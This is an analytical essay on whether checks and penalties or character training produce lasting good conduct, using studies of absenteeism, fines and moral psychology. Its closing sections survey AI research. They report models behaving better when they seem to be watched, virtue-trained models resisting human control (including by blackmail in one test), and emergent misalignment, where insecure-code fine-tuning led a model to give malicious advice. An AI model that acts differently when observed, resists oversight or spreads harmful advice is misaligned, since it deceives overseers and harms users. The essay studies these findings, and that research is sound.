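Oversight depends on someone doing the checking and acting on what they find, which raises a difficulty like the one Xunzi faced over the inventors of ritual. In 2008 the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported on an attempt to stop government nurses in the Indian state of Rajasthan from missing work. A charity recorded whether the nurses were at their posts, and the health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees. Attendance improved greatly at first. Then the administration began to excuse more and more absences, and after about a year and a half the scheme had no effect. The nurses had responded to penalties as the theory predicts, but the officials had little reason to keep imposing them.

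Denmark avoids much of this trouble because its employers and banks have little to gain by lying about other people's income. But nobody files a report on whether a man comforts his neighbour or tells his wife the truth, and a state that tried to collect such reports would do a good deal of harm. Oversight has a better record than trying to change the person where outsiders can observe an act and agree on what counts as a violation. Those conditions hold for much of tax, parking and road building, but only for a fairly small part of what people mean by good character.

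Checking on people can affect their behaviour even after it stops. Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw found that randomly audited British taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The effect lasted longer for steady kinds of income, such as pensions, which suggests that people found it harder to hide money once the tax authority knew about it. The audits may not have made them more honest.

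Penalties can also leave conduct worse than before. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six centres, chosen at random, introduced a small fine. Lateness rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and started seeing it as a service they could buy. A larger fine might well have worked while it lasted, but cancelling the small one didn't restore whatever had previously made most parents punctual.

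## Does installing values act on the wrong layer?

Critics of character training often explain its weak results by saying that it changes the wrong thing. Their argument usually has this form:

1. Training of this kind changes X, such as the values a person professes or the way she usually behaves.
2. Stable good conduct depends on Y.
3. Changing X does not change Y.
4. So training of this kind does not produce stable good conduct.

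Critics who think installing values acts on the wrong layer disagree about which layer is the right one. Some think it is the situation or institution a person is in. Others think it is her judgement, meaning her ability to see what a situation calls for, or her motive for behaving well.

The strength of this wrong-layer argument depends on step 2. If good conduct depends on Y alone, the training is useless. If it depends on both X and Y, the training is insufficient but still useful, just as a car needs both petrol and a charged battery to start.

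A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by testing both changes, separately and together. Suppose schools like Ruth's pin up a list that ranks pupils by spelling marks, which tempts pupils to cheat. Some schools get an honesty course, some take down the list, some do both and some do neither. The invented figures below are the average number of answers that pupils change when marking their own tests.

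| Schools | If only the situation matters | If both matter separately | If each needs the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Course only | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| List removed only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The course has no effect by itself in either the first or the last column of figures, so a trial that only compared schools with and without the course couldn't distinguish the two cases. The federal trial in 84 schools made that kind of comparison, so its result fits both the wrong-layer argument and the view that lessons work only in a school whose rules support them.

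### Is it the situation?

Harman thinks we should put less effort into moral education and more into arranging institutions so that people don't end up in situations where they will act badly. He bases this on the experiments on helping and obedience, and on what happened in Nazi Germany, Bosnia and Somalia.

Harman also draws on the political theorist Russell Hardin, who explained the violence in the former Yugoslavia without assuming that it came from old ethnic hatreds. When resources are limited, a group that gains control of them can share them among its members. The group has to tell members from outsiders and stop members from defecting, and a shared religion or ethnicity helps with both. The threat that one group will form leads others to organise against it, and if enough is at stake they fight. Harman thinks that people who blame hatred may conclude that nothing can be done, whereas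 people who see how the situation produces violence can look for ways to change it.

This is a good reason to examine the situation first. But people's dispositions could still matter, because leaders may find it easier to form such a group where people already distrust their neighbours. Nazi indoctrination, for example, seems to have worked best in districts with a history of antisemitic voting.

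If only the situation mattered, changing an institution would change how nearly everyone in it behaves, and people in the same situation would behave alike whatever their upbringing. Parking enforcement in New York came close to having the first effect, but the diplomats who parked on the same streets under immunity did not behave alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many psychologists had left the situationist movement by the 1980s and that very few would now accept its early claims.

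Harman could reply that the diplomats acquired their habits from years under other institutions, not from lessons in virtue. This is plausible, but it means that institutions can change people in ways that last after they leave. If he accepts that, he can't treat building character and improving institutions as rival projects.

### Can character and institutions support each other?

The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse agrees with Harman that good institutions are necessary. Harman suggests that her position is best understood as the claim that the right institutions would encourage people to develop good traits, and people with those traits would keep the institutions going. On this view, asking whether to improve the person or the situation is a mistake, because neither improvement would last without the other.

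The philosopher Maria Merritt goes further and argues that virtues can depend permanently on particular relationships and settings. She takes this view from David Hume. As Harman explains it, a person's traits consist in how she behaves in the life she leads, not in how she would behave in some other life. Most people in Connecticut in the 1930s might have gone along with the persecution of Jews if they had lived in Germany, but on Merritt's view this doesn't make them as bad as the Germans who did.

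On Merritt's view, if Ruth is honest only because her friends and teachers expect it, she can still count as honest while she lives among them. The school then has to keep those surroundings in place, as Benedict did by keeping his monks in the monastery, but it doesn't have to make her honesty independent of them.

The disadvantage is that people move to new surroundings, and their existing surroundings can also change. German neighbours, employers and officials who had supported decent behaviour in 1925 supported persecution ten years later. A virtue that depends on social support is least reliable when that support is most corrupt, which is also when other people most need that virtue. German society before the Nazis looked much like others of its time, so Hursthouse concludes that if the Holocaust happened because Germans lacked virtue, people elsewhere probably lacked it too and might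 have done the same.

Merritt's view may still describe most people accurately. If so, a society that wants decent conduct to survive a bad government can't rely only on schools. It also needs churches, courts, newspapers and families that the government doesn't control, so that a person who refuses to take part still has somebody who approves of her.

### Who arranges the situations?

According to Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, situationists want moral education to shift from developing character to managing situations. One way is to teach people to avoid temptation. But a person has to care about being honest or faithful before she will bother. The woman in Doris's example can refuse the dinner only if, when the invitation arrives, she wants to stay faithful more than she wants to go. Doris's advice is still good, because refusing the invitation takes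 less character than resisting temptation at dinner, though it still takes some.

Institutions have a similar problem, because they need officials who care enough to keep them working, and the officials in Rajasthan did not. A mayor with an excellent policy on corruption can still cancel the audits once they involve his brother. This gives voters a reason to consider candidates' character, though Harman complains that they pay attention to supposed character instead of policies.

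James Madison, who helped draft the American Constitution, wanted to set officials against each other so that the government would not depend on their goodness. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". But he also thought that a republic needs more virtue in its citizens than other forms of government do. Checks can greatly reduce the number of good people an institution needs, but not to zero, because if everyone is willing to make a corrupt bargain, the people meant to check each other can make one with each other.

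In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give two cases in which much depended on individuals. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

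We remember these men because they turned out to be right. An officer who ignored a real attack would also have been using his own judgement. It is also hard to tell from Petrov's case what kind of training helps, since he needed to understand the warning system as well as care about the consequences. But no institution can have a rule for every emergency, and a rule that usually works can be disastrous in an unusual case.

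This reply doesn't prove that everybody needs moral training, because an institution may need only a few decent people in important positions. But nobody knows which schoolchildren will later hold those positions, which is a reason to train everyone if the training works at all.

### Is it judgement?

A person can hold good values and still act badly because she misreads the situation. Ruth did this when she reported a classmate for cheating, although the school had arranged the help he was getting. A stronger belief that cheating is wrong would only have made her report him sooner.

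Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, puts this in a simple formula. The article is about AI, but the formula also works for people:

act = π(state, estimated situation)

Here the state includes a person's feelings and dispositions, and π is the policy that turns her state and her reading of the situation into an act. Training in values may improve both the state and the policy, but she can still do the wrong thing if she misreads the situation. Two people with the same policy will act differently if only one of them understands what is happening, unless their readings lead to the same act. In that case, an observer can't tell them apart.

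If poor judgement is the main problem, people should behave badly mostly when a situation is unclear, and much better once it becomes clear. Some bystander research supports this. In a 1972 experiment, Russell Clark and Larry Word had students overhear a maintenance man fall. Everybody helped when he cried out in pain, whether they were alone or in a group, but far fewer did when he made no sound after the fall. The hurried seminarians who never noticed the man by the road also fit this explanation.

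But many people behave badly even when they understand the situation. Milgram's participants could hear the man screaming. Most of the children who told Hartshorne and May that cheating was wrong had cheated. A few might not have thought of changing an answer as cheating, but most probably did. Better judgement would therefore help with only some bad conduct.

Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that situationist experiments test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotypical ways, which virtue ethics never meant by character. She thinks situationists leave out practical wisdom. Harman replies that the results still matter if they cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about character. Both points are reasonable, but Kamtekar's also applies to schools. A school that teaches honesty one month and courage the next is training separate dispositions,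 much like the "bag of virtues" Kohlberg criticised. If it fails, we learn little about whether schools could train judgement.

Kohlberg's own method doesn't test this either, although pupils spend hours judging dilemmas. A written dilemma identifies the morally important facts, so in Zare's terms the pupil is given the estimate and only has to choose the act. By contrast, nobody at Ruth's school told her that there was anything to find out about the boy she reported.

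In the 1980s, the psychologist Muriel Bebeau and her colleagues developed a test of whether dental students notice ethical problems that nobody points out. The students listened to recorded conversations with patients and responded as if they were the dentist, and the researchers scored what each student had noticed. Teaching improved these scores, which were only modestly related to scores for moral reasoning. This suggests that noticing a moral problem is a separate skill that people can learn. But a student who knows she is taking an ethics test will look for problems, which she may not do when she is busy with patients. To test the judgement version properly, researchers would have to train people to notice such problems and then secretly observe them at work.

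### Is it motive?

Training can also change a person's behaviour while she still acts for approval or reward. We would then expect her to behave well only while someone is watching or rewarding her, and to try to look good when that is easier than being good.

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found this pattern in adults in the 1990s. They asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to a stranger. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers suggested that tossing a coin might be fair, and provided one. About half the participants tossed it, in private. A fair toss would have given them the better task half the time, but across several studies 85 to 90 per cent of them assigned it to themselves, about the same share as among participants who didn't toss the coin. Those who tossed it seem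 to have wanted to feel fair without risking the dull task.

These people had learned that fairness is important, and most of them said afterwards that tossing the coin was the most moral way to decide. Teaching them to value fairness more highly might have led more of them to toss the coin without making their decisions any fairer.

However, when participants sat in front of a mirror, about half of those who tossed the coin gave themselves the better task. The groups were small, but the result suggests that their wish to be fair was real and that a small change in the situation led them to act on it. If so, their behaviour depended on motive and situation together, and the two are not separate layers.

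The studies of reward also only partly support the motive version. Rewarding toddlers with toys made them help less, as this version predicts, but praising them did not. Praise is a form of approval, so the wish for approval doesn't always undermine a better motive. In older theories of training, such as Benedict's, people also begin with poor motives and acquire better ones. A critic defending the motive version would have to show that people who begin by acting for approval rarely develop better motives. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

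Conduct that depends on approval can also be quite stable, because most people spend most of their lives among others whose opinion they care about. It fails in the situations the pressure test covers, such as a private coin toss or an empty classroom with an answer key. How much this matters depends on the job. We might accept such conduct in a shop assistant who works beside colleagues, but not in a night nurse with the only key to the drug cupboard.

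The critics' remedies also conflict. An auditor who makes theft risky improves the situation but may leave people honest only out of fear, which critics who blame motive would object to. A teacher who stops giving rewards to protect children's motives gives up one way of managing the situation. So even if some form of the wrong-layer argument is correct, a school can't use it to decide what to do until the critic has identified the right layer and shown that something can change it.

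### Was the training just too weak?

Defenders of moral education often reply that the programmes were too small to show anything, and Aristotle would not have expected much from programmes of this size. A weekly 45-minute lesson for 30 weeks adds up to 22.5 hours. That is less than half of one per cent of the about 5,100 hours a year that a child is awake, at 14 hours a day.

Dismissing this reply would be unfair, but people could use it to excuse any failure. The number of hours is also a poor guide to results. More than five years of visits produced no measurable benefit for the boys in Cambridge and Somerville, while about 14 hours of training may have helped the boys in Montreal for decades.

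A better check is to see whether the training changed X, the thing it worked on directly. If X didn't change, the training was too weak or badly designed, and the result says nothing about whether X matters. If X changed and conduct didn't, the target was probably wrong. Three earlier studies give different answers:

- The careful trial of self-control exercises found no improvement in self-control itself, so it can't show that self-control is unimportant for good conduct.
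- Pupils who studied Narnia learned a good deal about the virtues but did not report behaving better. This counts against knowledge of virtue as a target, at least in the short term.
- Adults who practised compassion gave away more money, so for generosity the practice seems to have reached something that matters.

The term "installing values" covers all three kinds of training. The argument that it acts on the wrong layer is fairly convincing against teaching people about virtue, but much less convincing against practice that changes what they feel.

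### Can developers train character into a language model?

People now make the same argument about AI. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the responses they want. Some essayists say fine-tuning can't produce real values. *Beyond the Cage*, by Thorus, Janet and Weaver AI, compares it to locking a boy in a room with a list of rules, but offers no evidence.

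Zare argues more carefully that fine-tuning does alter a model's internal workings, but that good answers in a test don't show what produced them. They might come from a stable disposition or from a reaction to signs of a test. Zare cites a 2024 experiment in which a commercial model complied with its training more when the context indicated that it was being observed. This is the motive version applied to machines. Zare proposes temporarily disturbing a model's internal state and seeing whether its good conduct returns. The result would be compared with that of a second model that does equally well in tests but has learned only to react to test cues. The article reports no such experiment.

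Other critics expect circumstances such as commercial competition and users' instructions to decide how AI systems behave. MacAskill and Davidson accept that these forces matter a lot. They reply that companies already succeed with AI systems that differ in character, and that market pressure has little effect on how these systems behave in rare events such as a coup. They offer arguments for this but no experiments.

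Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, defend virtue as a training target because they want dispositions that survive a change of incentives or partners. One method they discuss trains a system to maximise:

*J* = E[*R*] − *λL*

E[*R*] is the system's expected reward, *L* measures how far its choices differ from those of a virtuous model, and *λ* sets how much those differences count. In a simple game, a higher *λ* produced more honest choices. But *L* compares only choices, so it would give Ruth and Daniel the same score. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether such methods turn all ethical guidance back into a single reward.

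Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, fine-tuned models using a constitution (a written set of principles) based on Aristotelian virtue. These models were good at refusing harmful requests but resisted human control more than other models. Models trained to be subordinate to people resisted control less but were worse at refusing harmful requests. Both patterns appeared in what the models said and in what they did in simulated jobs.

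The title overstates this finding. The virtuous constitution included instructions to value autonomy and self-worth, so some resistance was to be expected. One test also counted both blackmail and asking the company to reconsider as resistance. Still, the result counts against the wrong-layer argument, because the constitution's values did affect the models' behaviour, and the problem was which values it contained.

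### Why does bad conduct spread in models when honesty doesn't in children?

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAI model on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers to a small set of chosen questions were like this. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same code for a computer security class. The spread of bad behaviour therefore depended on the motive the examples implied as well as the behaviour they showed.

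Evans told Qureshi (2026) that fine-tuning probably changes the character the model plays. A helpful assistant who is malicious only about code would be a very odd character, and few like it appear in the training text. He expects the effects of good training to spread to other subjects too, and there is some evidence that they do. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a small model that gave unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Training it to refuse only one kind of request, either for harassment or for help with illegal acts, also made it safer on other subjects. Even the least successful version cut harmful answers by about 56 percentage points.

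Hartshorne and May found the opposite pattern in children, whose honesty on one test was a poor guide to their honesty on another. But their correlation of 0.23 describes how consistently children differed from each other, while the experiments with models measure how far training moved the average. If a lesson made every child dishonestly change one fewer answer on every test, it would improve honesty across all the tests, but the correlation between them would stay at 0.23.

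Models and children also learn differently. Before fine-tuning, a model has processed a great many descriptions of good and bad people, so a few thousand examples may be enough to switch it from one character to another. A child learns from only one life, in which parents, friends and teachers reward different things in different places. Children also get tired, hungry and afraid of failing, and nothing in a model's training clearly corresponds to this.

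Models don't always generalise broadly, either. Evans's team trained one on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous seafood, and it behaved badly only when a question involved the sea. It responded normally when someone asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry.
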